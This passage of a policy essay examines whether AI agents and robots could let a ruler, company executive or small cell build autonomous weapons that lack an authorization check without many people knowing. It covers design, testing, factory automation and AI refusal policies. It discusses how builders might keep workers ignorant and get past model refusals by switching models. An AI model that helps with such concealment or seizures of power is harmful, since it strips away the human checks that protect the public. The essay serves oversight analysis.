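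The system succeeded on all 14 benchmark problems within six rounds, while a single run of the solver without the agents succeeded on 57%. The problems were small, though, with two to four variables per system, and 12 of the 14 systems were stable without a controller. The agents could also relax a requirement that proved too strict, so meeting the requirements is less impressive than it sounds. The proof covers only the equations, so a proven controller can still crash the aircraft if the equations describe it badly.

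This division of work is sensible because the language model never has to do the mathematics that the controller's safety depends on. The model replaces the specialist who knows how to set up the problem for the solver. A builder of small drones may not need that specialist anyway, since open-source autopilots already contain working controllers.

### Which kind of design a replacement weapon needs

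Automation has gone furthest in optimising designs whose basic architecture is fixed. The stent and the Berkeley processor are examples, and agents have done similar work on a whole vehicle. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Design Space Exploration in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), agents chose the computing hardware and software settings of a robotaxi in a driving simulator. With the same number of trials, they found more of the best trade-offs than a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps and recombines the most successful options. In all three projects, people had already settled the basic design and built the system for testing changes.

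Agents are weakest at designing new architectures. FunCADBench tests this most directly, and its hardest mechanisms are far simpler than an aircraft. Verkor's processor was new in its details, but the description specified a five-stage layout that has been standard for decades. None of these experiments had agents design a complete new vehicle that somebody then built and operated.

Adapting a known design lies in between, and the evidence for it is patchy. Quilter's tool did nearly all of the layout for an existing circuit design. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the equivalent work AI can do for a vehicle, where new components can change the weight, balance, wiring and cooling at once. Agents can do many of the calculations, but an engineer still has to recognize which ones a change requires.

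A builder who can copy an existing vehicle mostly needs to adapt it to make a replacement weapon. Leaving out the authorization check need not change the aircraft's shape or engine. A head of state may already control the drawings and the firms that produced them, and a small cell can buy a civilian drone. An AI company executive who wanted a military jet would have a harder time, because even a captured or purchased jet does not come with its tolerances or the reasons for them, and some of its makers' knowledge is tacit.

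Copying saves design work even without AI. If copying removed all 40 person-years of hardware design from the invented example, 160 person-years would remain without AI, or about 107 people for 18 months. If each person had a 2% chance of refusing or disclosing, the chance that nobody did would rise from 7% to 12%. If AI also made the assumed savings in the other stages, 56 person-years would remain, or about 37 people, and the chance would be 47% instead of 38%. Removing the remaining hardware designers helps the builder, but by less than these increases if those designers would never have learned that the check was missing.

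The third premise therefore matters most to a builder who wants something that does not exist yet. The tiny drones in Forethought's coup scenario are an example, because a company that had to invent them could not copy an existing design. It would need agents that can create new architectures, and it would have to build and fly prototypes to find out whether the simulations had left anything out.

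## Testing and integration: what simulation can and cannot replace

The fourth premise is that AI agents can do the testing and integration. They could take over the test engineers' work, or better simulation could make much of the real testing unnecessary. Most of the public evidence concerns simulation, but engineers build and fly prototypes because a simulation contains only what somebody put into it.

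### From the simulator to the field

Testing usually starts in software. A simulator imitates the vehicle, its sensors and the weather, and the control code flies the simulated vehicle. This exposes logic errors and badly chosen control settings, such as ones that make the aircraft overshoot a turn every time. Simulation needs no land or airspace, and a computer can run many flights at once. AI agents already do much of this work, as they did in Ramos Silva and Burke's drone project.

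Hardware-in-the-loop tests, which run the software on the vehicle's real electronics, show whether the computer runs the software fast enough, whether messages between components arrive late, and whether the system recovers when one part restarts. The tests run in real time, so an hour of flight takes an hour on the test bench, and running more tests per day requires more benches. An AI agent can start the runs and read the logs overnight, but a person still has to wire the equipment and replace burned-out parts.

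Ground tests of the assembled vehicle show how its parts affect each other. An engine may shake a connector loose, or a radio may disturb a compass. Field trials add gusts, dust, glare and bad reception. They require land where a crash will hurt nobody, airspace free of other aircraft, suitable weather, and people to prepare the vehicle, watch it and collect any debris. Outsiders are also most likely to notice the work at this stage.

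The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system performs in simulation and in reality. Liang and colleagues' simulator, for example, lacked the hardware needed to confirm more than half of the autopilot faults their agents suspected. Engineers can narrow the gap by varying the simulated conditions widely, so that the software has to cope with all of them. They can also correct the simulator to match measurements of the real vehicle, but only once they have one.

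### Aircraft that learned in simulation

The best case for relying on simulation comes from flight policies, which are programs, usually neural networks, that turn sensor readings into control commands. A flight policy can learn by trial and error in a simulator, where crashes don't damage any hardware.

Drone racing was an early success for training in simulation. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported in 2023 that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They trained its policy in a simulator that they had corrected with a small amount of real flight data. In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. People built and maintained both drones, and both flew marked courses where nobody was trying to hide the gates.

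The US Air Force applied the same idea to a full-sized combat aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16, although its best-known results are now three years old. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the project, reports in *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that AI went from simulated dogfights to controlling a real F-16 in less than three years. An AI pilot had beaten a human in all five fights of a simulated contest, but according to The Washington Times (2024), its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

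The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that two pilots sat in the cockpit to monitor the systems and switch between AI pilots, and that they never had to take over. People on the ground made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during those flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight, according to Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Some of the changes were presumably new experiments rather than repairs. Kohler names eleven participating organisations, five of them companies. The Air Force and DARPA did not say whether the AI or the human won the real dogfights.

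The European defence company Helsing moved much faster in 2025. It says that Centaur, its air-combat AI, can gain decades of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours (Helsing, 2025). If "decades" means at least 20 years, the simulators together produced experience more than 7,000 times faster than real flying could. Centaur then flew a Gripen E, a fighter made by Sweden's Saab, over the Baltic Sea, where it manoeuvred against an opponent beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. Breaking Defense reports three flights in May and June, the third against a real Gripen D. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

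Helsing and Saab say the project took less than six months from conception to flight. Jennings reports in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* that officials had already presented it at a conference in November 2024. The idea is therefore probably somewhat older, but half a year is still very quick for a fighter.

Part of the reason is that the aircraft already worked. Both companies credit the Gripen's software architecture, which let engineers add the new program without rebuilding the rest. Like the X-62A, the Gripen had human engineers, test pilots and years of earlier flying behind it. These flights show that a builder who controls a proven aircraft can make it autonomous with little real flying. They are much weaker evidence that someone with an unproven airframe could do the same. In all of these projects, engineers tested the AI, and no AI agent did the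 test engineers' jobs.

### Obstacles that a small group could ignore

Armies have been slower to adopt such systems than these results might suggest. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to explain why. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities, and sorted the obstacles into eight categories. The right-hand column of the table applies these categories to a small illegitimate group, a case Steckler does not discuss.

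| Obstacle | One of Steckler's examples | Would it hold back a small illegitimate group? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object detection on small devices is roughly 30% worse than in the laboratory | Yes, unless the group accepts poor performance |
| Cultural inertia | The Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with an unsuitable drone | No |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had to buy through the armed services' existing contracts | No |
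| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | No |
| Industrial challenges | American drones depend on Chinese batteries and other parts | Mainly if it wants large numbers |
| Testing and evaluation | An uncrewed helicopter first flew in 2013 but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | It can skip the approval, but the faults remain |
| Integration into military units | Apache crews were too busy to work with their drone | Hardly, though its own parts still have to work together |
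| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to strike | No, since avoiding approval is the purpose of the weapon |

Five of the eight sources of delay in Steckler's paper would hardly affect such a group, because they come from the size of the US military and from its rules. Most would also shrink for a ruler who can ignore the rules. Because so much of the delay it describes is institutional, the paper is a poor guide to how long an illegitimate project would take.

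A drone has to carry the computer that recognises its targets, and a small drone cannot carry much. Cameras struggle in rain, dust and smoke. Opponents also set out decoys or hide, and US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. More training does not always help. Steckler cites research in which self-driving cars trained on crash data swerved so hard that they crashed more often.

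Steckler expects the computing and sensor problems to be solved soon for large aircraft such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, but thinks small, cheap drones still need significant breakthroughs. This hinders an illegitimate builder, because the drones that are easiest to build and test have the most trouble flying without a person. The builder could reduce the difficulty by choosing targets crudely.

Testing is partly an engineering matter and partly a procedural one. The Pentagon now has a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, according to War on the Rocks, a defence website. But waiving a test does not fix any faults it would have found. The Switchblade drone performed badly in Ukraine because its trials had not prepared it for heavy electronic jamming. Rushing can also cause delays, as in Steckler's account of THAAD, an American missile defence system. Lockheed won the contract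 in 1992 and began tests in 1995. After years of failures, it blamed rushed development and poor quality control. The first system entered service in 2008.

Testing takes a substantial share of the effort even without such setbacks. Steckler cites a RAND study in which testing accounted for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. The invented staffing example assigned 20% of the labour to testing and integration, which looks about right, though the RAND figures measure cost rather than labour.

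### Testing every day in Ukraine

An army can drop much of its testing and approval procedure when it has to, as Ukraine has done. Before 2022, testing and approving an uncrewed system there took one to two years. Steckler reports that it can now take as little as two weeks. Ukrainian volunteers can field useful military AI software in weeks, while much of the Pentagon struggles to do so with far more time and money, according to CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs*. Integration can also be quick. Steckler reports that fitting new AI software to the many kinds of hand-built and 3D-printed drones takes hours of engineering work. This is inconvenient for an army with hundreds of designs, but a builder with a single design would have little trouble with it.

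NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* reports that teams at The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, test its drones every day. In one test in a field outside Kyiv, a pilot flew a drone carrying no explosive, selected a target and let go of the controls once the drone had locked on. The drone then flew itself to the target, a car that another employee was driving along a dirt road.

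The company trained the software on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles. The software takes over for at most the last 500 metres, and the company says that a human always selects the target. The drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon by the definition used here. Its daily tests cover only the final part of what an autonomous weapon would have to do, not finding a target or deciding to attack it.

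NPR mentions three people working in the field: the head of the test and integration team, the pilot and the driver. Three people working full time for 18 months would do 4.5 person-years of work. The invented example left 28 person-years of testing and integration even after automation, so a real small drone may take far less work. If each of the three had a 2% chance of refusing or disclosing, the chance that none did would be 94%. But these three don't do all the work. Other engineers fix the faults the team finds, and soldiers in the dozens of military units that use the drone do a lot of testing that the company could never do in a field.

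Testing a small drone takes few people even without AI agents, and agents would not reduce the number by much. They might read the flight records and correct the code before the next morning, but someone would still have to drive the car.

The American LUCAS attack drone suggests that this can be true of somewhat larger weapons. Its maker, SpektreWorks, won a contract in summer 2025, and the drone was in combat less than a year later. Steckler writes that the company may have as few as fifteen employees. It had an existing weapon to copy, the Iranian Shahed. Its customer was the US military, so surely more than fifteen people helped to test the drone.

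Even Ukraine has not achieved full autonomy through testing. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is recruiting more, because humans still outperform the autonomous systems available. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, but the strikes remain imprecise, and every system still needs at least one human pilot.

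### Skills that nobody wrote down

Experienced engineers also rely on tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice that is hard to write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons design depends on such skill, so if the designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who wanted the weapons later would partly have to reinvent them.

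Some of their evidence came from interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and specialists in computer modelling, according to the reprint of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The interviews covered only unclassified matters. The two sociologists' newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, reports that the designers insisted their computer programs, some up to a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. The sociologists put the number of fully experienced American designers at a few dozen at most. These designers had learned from full-scale tests whether their judgement was any good, and many were uneasy about having to rely on simulation instead.

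The rest of the evidence is historical. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. They spent part of that time producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so the four years can't be attributed to missing tacit knowledge alone. Britain is a clearer case in one respect, because several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Their copy also took longer than the original and was noticeably different.

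An AI model that has read every document on a weapon is in roughly the position of someone holding Fuchs's description. MacKenzie and Spinardi call tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human expertise into machines. If that is right, agents designing a new weapon would need either many real tests or experienced people to supply what the documents leave out. In the strong reading of the argument, no humans build the weapon, so the agents would have to rely on the tests.

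The history has held up better than the remark about machines. In 1995, programs meant to do expert work mostly followed rules that people had written down. Newer models learn from examples or from trial and error, and a flight policy like Swift's acquires a skill very similar to a cyclist's without anybody putting it into words. Language models have probably also picked up some unwritten workshop practice from repair guides, fault reports and arguments between hobbyists. But these models can learn only what somebody recorded. Few people write down how they knew that a motor sounded wrong, and nobody can have recorded how a vehicle behaves in flight before it has flown.

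The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest for small drones. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a state needs for a nuclear weapon, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, an institution that can manage a large construction project, and somewhere to test. A drone builder needs none of this on anything like that scale. Nuclear designers could not test a bomb every day, whereas The Fourth Law flies daily and can tolerate losing drones. Many hobbyists and civilian firms already know how to build drones, so the skill is not confined to a few dozen people. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted similar limits to their own argument, noting that useful skills can come from civilian industry and that a crude weapon might take much less work than a refined one.

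A new combat jet is more like the nuclear case, since prototypes are expensive, a crash can delay the programme by months, and few people have done the work before. American nuclear designers have worked without full tests since 1992. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that designers at the Livermore laboratory had great confidence in the American stockpile because experiments, computer programs and their colleagues' judgements agreed. Those weapons descended from designs that earlier generations had tested in full, whereas a company that invented a new kind of autonomous weapon would have no such record to compare its simulations with.

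### How much reliability is enough

The number of real trials a builder needs depends on how reliable the weapon has to be. Suppose that it works with probability R on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true reliability is at least R, the builder needs enough successes that a less reliable weapon would have produced them at most 5% of the time:

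Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

| Reliability to be shown | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

Even if all 21 flights of the X-62A had been successful trials of one unchanged program, they would have shown a reliability of only about 87%. On the same assumption, Centaur's three flights would have shown 37%. Neither project was meant to prove reliability, and the X-62A's software kept changing, which strictly speaking restarts the count. A simulator can complete 299 trials very quickly, but those trials show only that the weapon is reliable in the simulator.

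A team that flies ten small drones a day could complete 299 trials in a month. At the X-62A's rate, one jet would take more than a decade to do the same. A builder with several jets could fly more often, but each jet would need its own crew and airspace. Agents can therefore shorten real flights less than any other part of a jet's schedule, and by the speed-up formula, those flights limit the gain from doing everything else faster.

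A small cell that doesn't mind frequent failures or harm to bystanders can stop testing early. It avoids most of the work that the Pentagon's testers do to show that a weapon will not endanger nearby troops or break the laws of war. But a failure can still set the group back if it draws attention. The Yemen cell's rocket apparently failed in its first known test, and a group wanted by the authorities may not get many more attempts.

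An army at war can also tolerate many failures, because it can try again. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when a new system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." A ruler who plans to win a confrontation in one day cannot try again. If the weapons fail in the first hour, opponents learn that the threat was empty, and soldiers who were waiting to see who would win may join them.

The ruler's trials also have to match the conditions in which the weapons will be used. Jamming in the surrounding area would have affected any Switchblade, so a larger order would have brought more drones with the same weakness. A head of state can test weapons against the army's own jammers and air defences under the cover of an ordinary exercise, but the head of an AI company would struggle to arrange that without explaining why.

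Rehearsals on that scale need range crews, safety staff and engineers, and agents can take over the planning and analysis more easily than the work outdoors. The fourth premise is therefore false for now if it means that no people are needed. It is more plausible if it means that a small team could test a small drone, but that never took many people. A ruler with a larger force would also find it hard to keep the remaining testers ignorant, since a full rehearsal would show them that nobody has to approve the shot. The ruler could have them rehearse with the authorization check in place and remove it afterwards, but the weapons would then go into action with software that nobody had tested in the field.

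## Production: factories, suppliers and robots

After the trials, the builder has to make as many weapons as the plan requires. A small cell that wants one drone can use the prototype, so it has almost nothing left to produce. A ruler who wants several hundred needs a factory, and an AI company executive would first have to get one.

The fifth premise is that production needs few people who know they are helping to build a weapon. A builder could automate the physical work, so that few people are present at all, or spread it over suppliers and workers who see only ordinary parts and don't learn what the parts are for. Only the first method depends on AI, since the second has been possible for as long as labour has been divided.

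In the invented staffing example, keeping production workers from knowing what they were making would help the builder about as much as replacing them with robots. Production took 20 of the project's 200 person-years, and 18 of those remained after AI was used. If robots did nine tenths of production, the whole project would need 56 person-years, or about 37 people for 18 months. If each person has a 2% chance of refusing or disclosing the project, the chance that nobody does would rise from 38% to 47%. If people instead did the 18 person-years of production without knowing what they were making, about 36 people would know about the weapon, and the chance would be 48%.

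### Workers who see only a part

A motor supplier may never learn what its motors are for, but a weapon usually contains at least one part with no innocent use, and the workers who do the final assembly see nearly the whole weapon. This may not matter in a government arms plant, where the workers already expect to build weapons and never read the software that lacks the authorization check. It matters much more to a company that claims to make delivery drones, because its workers could see that they are building something else.

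A worker who works out the purpose will probably be angry, so 2% may be too low for that person. It is hard to know how often workers find out, because a deception that nobody noticed leaves no record. Keeping workers ignorant may also lengthen the schedule, since they are less likely to notice when a part matches the drawing but will fail in use.

### Fixed robots and their human colleagues

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most do simple work. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59% of newly installed robots move things or load other machines, and 16% weld or solder.

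Factory robots still work among many people. Yeni Şafak reports 374 robots per 10,000 workers in the Turkish car industry, or one for every 27 people, and one for every 192 in Turkish manufacturing as a whole. Türkiye ranks only seventeenth in the world for new robot installations, so the most automated plants elsewhere surely need fewer people per robot. A new weapons factory can still need thousands of people, as Anduril's plans for its Ohio plant show.

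Traditional robot arms are fast and precise, but engineers have to program every motion in advance. This programming is worthwhile for a part that a factory will make a million times, but much less so for a few hundred drones whose design keeps changing.

### Robots that learn a task

The makers of general-purpose robots hope to get around this with machines that learn from examples and can handle objects that are slightly out of place. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives unusually full figures for one plant. ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, has used about a dozen humanoid robots to load and unload its machines. In a year they ran for around 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. At the robot's pace, a 2% failure rate would mean about one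 failure every half hour, and someone would have to step in whenever the robot couldn't recover by itself.

Getting that far took about 15,000 practice grasps and repeated adjustments to the grip and the software. Oil stains, changing light and people walking about caused problems that had not appeared in laboratory tests.

The Shanghai company AgiBot claims better results at a tablet factory in Nanchang. Four of its robots worked an eight-hour shift there, according to 24 Chasa's *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника*. Each final quality check took them 18 to 20 seconds, about as long as it takes people, and the factory planned to have 100 of the robots by the third quarter of 2026. Lebanon24's *روبوتات صينية تنفّذ عشرات آلاف المهام داخل مصنع* describes a longer trial in the same city. AgiBot's robots inspected products and moved materials for 64 hours over six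 days, completing over 60,000 tasks with 99.99% success. That is about six failures, or roughly one every ten hours for the whole group.

In May 2026, the US company Figure livestreamed its robots sorting parcels for eight hours. Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026) reports the company's claim that the robots had no human help and matched the human pace of about three seconds a parcel. Figure had earlier run the same task for one hour.

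These claims come from companies that sell robots, and in each case the robots repeated a few motions in one place. Robots do worse in places they haven't seen before. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots, by the company's own count, completed 56% of household tasks, such as making beds and folding towels, in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%, so the method is improving quickly. A weapons factory should be easier for robots than an unfamiliar home, because the builder can arrange it around them. But the robots could have to learn to handle new parts each time the weapon changes.

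None of these trials had robots assemble a whole product. City News Service reports that humanoid robots are not expected to do the wiring, welding, painting or polishing of cars for at least eight years. Fixed robots already weld, so wiring is probably the bigger obstacle to building a drone. Loose cables are probably hard for robots to handle in the same way that fabric is. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that a robot separating two pieces of fabric will distort them if it grips too hard and lose them if it grips too lightly.

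Reliability is the other common objection. Many industrial customers want robots to be running 99.99% of the time, because a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. At 99%, a factory loses about five hours of production a month. The robot maker Agility had reached 99.99% in some specific applications but not in general-purpose work. AgiBot's 99.99% is the share of tasks that succeeded, not the share of time the line was running, so it doesn't show that its robots meet this standard. Someone building weapons in secret might not care about the lost money, but each stoppage that the robots can't fix requires a technician, who will then see what the factory is making.

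McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* puts full-scale deployment years away and lists four unsolved problems: working safely without fences, staying in operation, dexterity and cost. A plant with no people in it hardly needs to solve the safety problem, but it depends more than any ordinary plant on its robots staying in operation.

The number of humanoid robots is also still small. City News Service expects Chinese shipments to grow from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. Lebanon24 cites a lower count from the bank Morgan Stanley, of at most 12,000 sold last year. For now, robots can reduce the number of people in a factory, but they can't assemble a new weapon without any people there.

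### What a robot costs to run

Forethought expects robots to become cheaper than human workers, based on Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). It cites Todd's estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 once companies make these robots in large numbers.

Todd starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and works around the clock for three years, which is 26,280 hours. He adds a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, a little electricity and up to $10 an hour for the AI. To estimate future prices, he assumes that costs fall by 20% every time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.11, so the robot would cost roughly $10,000. It might eventually fall to $2,000, because a humanoid robot uses about a tenth of the materials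 in a car. Todd also expects AI to become three times as efficient each year, which makes its cost negligible after six years. His assumptions give these hourly costs:

| Cost per hour | $100,000 robot | $10,000 robot | $2,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $3.81 | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Maintenance | $3.81 | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| AI | $10.00 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
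| Total | $17.65 | $0.80 | $0.20 |

More than half of the $18 is for the AI, which Todd priced using OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. That estimate is probably out of date, since Tech Times reports that Figure's robots run all their AI on onboard chips.

The assumption of constant work is more doubtful. ZhaoFeng's robots ran for about 1,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Even if each robot ran that long, a $100,000 robot's hardware would cost $33 an hour instead of $4. ZhaoFeng's robots also took more than twice as long as a person on each part. Todd says he is considering robots that can truly take over human jobs, and that demand will be lower while robots perform poorly.

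The price of robots probably matters little to a ruler who wants to build a weapon without workers who might talk. Such a ruler would pay $50 an hour for robot labor as readily as $1. Cheap robots would have a larger effect indirectly, by leading ordinary companies to build automated factories that somebody could later use to make weapons.

### How fast automated industry could grow

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that industry would grow very fast if AI could do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that such AI could also control robots, because human operators have long used remote-controlled machines for skilled physical work. Today a shortage of workers limits how many factories are worth building. If machines did all the work, they could also make more machines. Using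 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, Binder calculates that physical output would then double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays.

Growth would be slower at first because there are so few robots. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years. He writes that after the transition, a state would need "no defense workers" to build its arsenal.

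Some tasks may resist automation. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. This is a good argument about growth, but a plant that keeps all its workers is no better at keeping a secret. If a weapons plant has 200 workers who all know what it makes, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or disclosing, the chance that nobody does is about 2%. If automating 19 tasks in 20 cuts the workforce to ten, the chance rises to about 82%. If the plant then grows twentyfold in the way Binder describes, it has 200 workers again, and the chance falls back to about 2%.

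Binder also thinks the early boom might bring more people into factories, since companies would compete for anyone who could build robots. A weapons project could therefore be hard to hide during the first years of rapid automation.

Todd's forecast depends on converting car factories to make robots, as car companies converted theirs to make aircraft and tanks in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If half of that capacity could go into robots weighing 80 kilograms each, it would produce nearly a billion a year, and Todd thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years. Without the car factories, production would have to double every year for 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster. Tesla can build a very large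 factory in about two years, and the same speed-up would reduce that to between ten weeks and a year.

A reader who commented on Todd's post objected that factories rarely limit production. Car plants depend on several layers of suppliers, and one missing component can halt production. The reader also thought that robots, with their many precise joints, are more like surgical robots or chipmaking equipment than cars. Because people build such machines largely by hand and would have to calibrate each robot, the reader estimated that going from the laboratory to mass production might take 20 years. AgiBot says it has built more than 15,000 robots, which suggests that the point about hand-building is out of date. The point about suppliers is stronger, and Todd accepts that a component such as a particular sensor might run short.

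A shortage that would prevent the production of a billion robots might not stop someone from building a thousand drones. They would need only one automated factory, but it would have to work, and its suppliers would have to keep delivering. Most of those suppliers would still employ people, so even a fully automated factory would depend partly on workers who don't know what they are helping to build.

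### What a factory could produce

The builder may not have to construct a weapons factory. In Forethought's coup scenario, the company's factories and robots are for civilian use until the chief executive orders the drones. The people who built the factories and robots had no weapons project to refuse or disclose, because none existed yet.

Forethought proposes that oversight should depend on what machinery could produce, whatever it was built to make. If an automated factory for general-purpose drones and robots could switch to making autonomous weapons quickly and discreetly, it should have safeguards against that from the start. Forethought would apply the same rule to a group of general-purpose robots that somebody could turn into a military force.

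Under Forethought's rule, an inspector at a plant that makes drones for surveying farmland would ask how many armed drones the plant could make in a month, how long the change would take, and how many people would have to help. An inspector who looks only for weapons will find none and may reasonably report that the plant is harmless. The answers to the three questions can differ greatly between two plants with identical products. One plant might have to teach 300 workers new jobs, and many of them would notice the change, while another might need only new instructions for its robots and a delivery of different parts, which perhaps only a handful of people would notice.

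General-purpose robots make weapons production harder to oversee because their ability to switch between products makes them both useful and dangerous. City News Service explains that small manufacturers want humanoid robots partly because their production lines often change products, which fixed arms can't easily handle. ZhaoFeng's 15,000 practice grasps suggest that switching is still slow. As robots learn faster, converting a factory to make weapons will also get faster, and an inspector's estimate of how long it takes could be out of date within a year.

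The rule could also cover too much. Car companies made tanks in wartime, so nearly any large factory could produce weapons given a few years. Forethought's condition that conversion be quick and discreet excludes most of them. The condition also means that a civilian plant should attract more scrutiny as its workforce shrinks, although a small workforce is normally just a sign of efficiency.

Who inspects a plant also matters. A government has good reason to inspect an AI company's drone plant, but if the plant belongs to the head of state, the inspectors may work for the person they are meant to check. For this reason, Forethought wants both the legislature and the executive to oversee military research, and wants even closer oversight of machinery that could make weapons for a coup. Even so, a legislature that inspects a plant only twice a year could easily miss a conversion that takes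 a week.

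## Whether the AI or its provider would refuse

The last premise is that the AI and the company that provides it will comply. An engineer who learns that a weapon has no authorization check can stop working on it or tell somebody outside. When AI agents replace the engineers, the power to refuse passes to the model, the company that runs it, and anyone who holds the model's weights (its parameters). A person with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without anyone's help.

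Far fewer separate decisions could then stop the builder. In the invented staffing example, agents took over the work of 85 of the 133 people. That work now depends on one model, and copies of the same model will mostly respond alike to the same request. If each of the 85 people had a 2% chance of refusing or disclosing, the chance that at least one would do so was about 82% (1 − 0.98^85). To give the same protection, the model would have to be that likely to refuse, and its refusal would have to end the project. Often a refusal won't end it, because usually only the user learns of it, and the user can try another model or give the work to a person.

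### Published rules and trained refusals

During training, developers teach a model to refuse some requests. They write down how it should behave, test it on many requests, and adjust it to make the preferred responses more likely. Because training only makes these responses more likely, a model can still refuse one request and answer a similar one. Some providers add classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and responses and can block them. Customers also agree to a usage policy that lists what they may not do.

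Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans customers from designing, producing or testing weapons. The ban explicitly covers software for targeting and fire control, and mounting weapons on drones or other autonomous vehicles. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The policy is less explicit about seizing power. Its section on democracy covers elections and civic participation but doesn't mention coups.

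Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how the model should behave, includes a short list of things Claude should never do. One is to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. The constitution compares Claude to one of the "many hands" that such seizures have always needed, and asks it to refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. Conventional weapons are not on the list, so Claude has to use judgement about them. The constitution covers only the general-access models, and some specialised models follow other rules.

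As of late 2025, OpenAI's usage policies also banned developing weapons. Its Model Spec, the equivalent of Claude's constitution, ruled out help with weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and mass surveillance. Google, by contrast, removed from its principles in February 2025 a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

The policies ban ordinary customers from using the AI to build a weapon, whether or not the weapon has an authorization check. Governments can get different terms. Anthropic's policy allows the company to adjust the restrictions for a government customer if it thinks the remaining safeguards are adequate.

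### Agents that follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose a more general rule, that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law even when the person they work for orders it. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman" and think the limit matters most for agents that work for governments. Forethought recommends a similar rule and adds that agents doing AI research should refuse to help anyone get around security or build a hidden loyalty into a new model.

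An AI agent that follows the law would be a real obstacle to a small cell, since privately building an armed drone is a crime almost everywhere. It would do much less to stop a head of state. If the only American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the government can rescind, the agent might find nothing illegal about designing a weapon that fires on one person's order, because the crime would come later, when somebody used it. Forethought also imagines a military system whose developers trained it to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which takes priority. That system would carry out illegal orders in some situations.

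An agent also has to recognise what it is working on. Software that keeps a moving vehicle in the centre of a camera image could be for a film crew, a rescue service or a weapon. A human engineer can see the building, the customers and the test range, while an agent may see only some files and a request.

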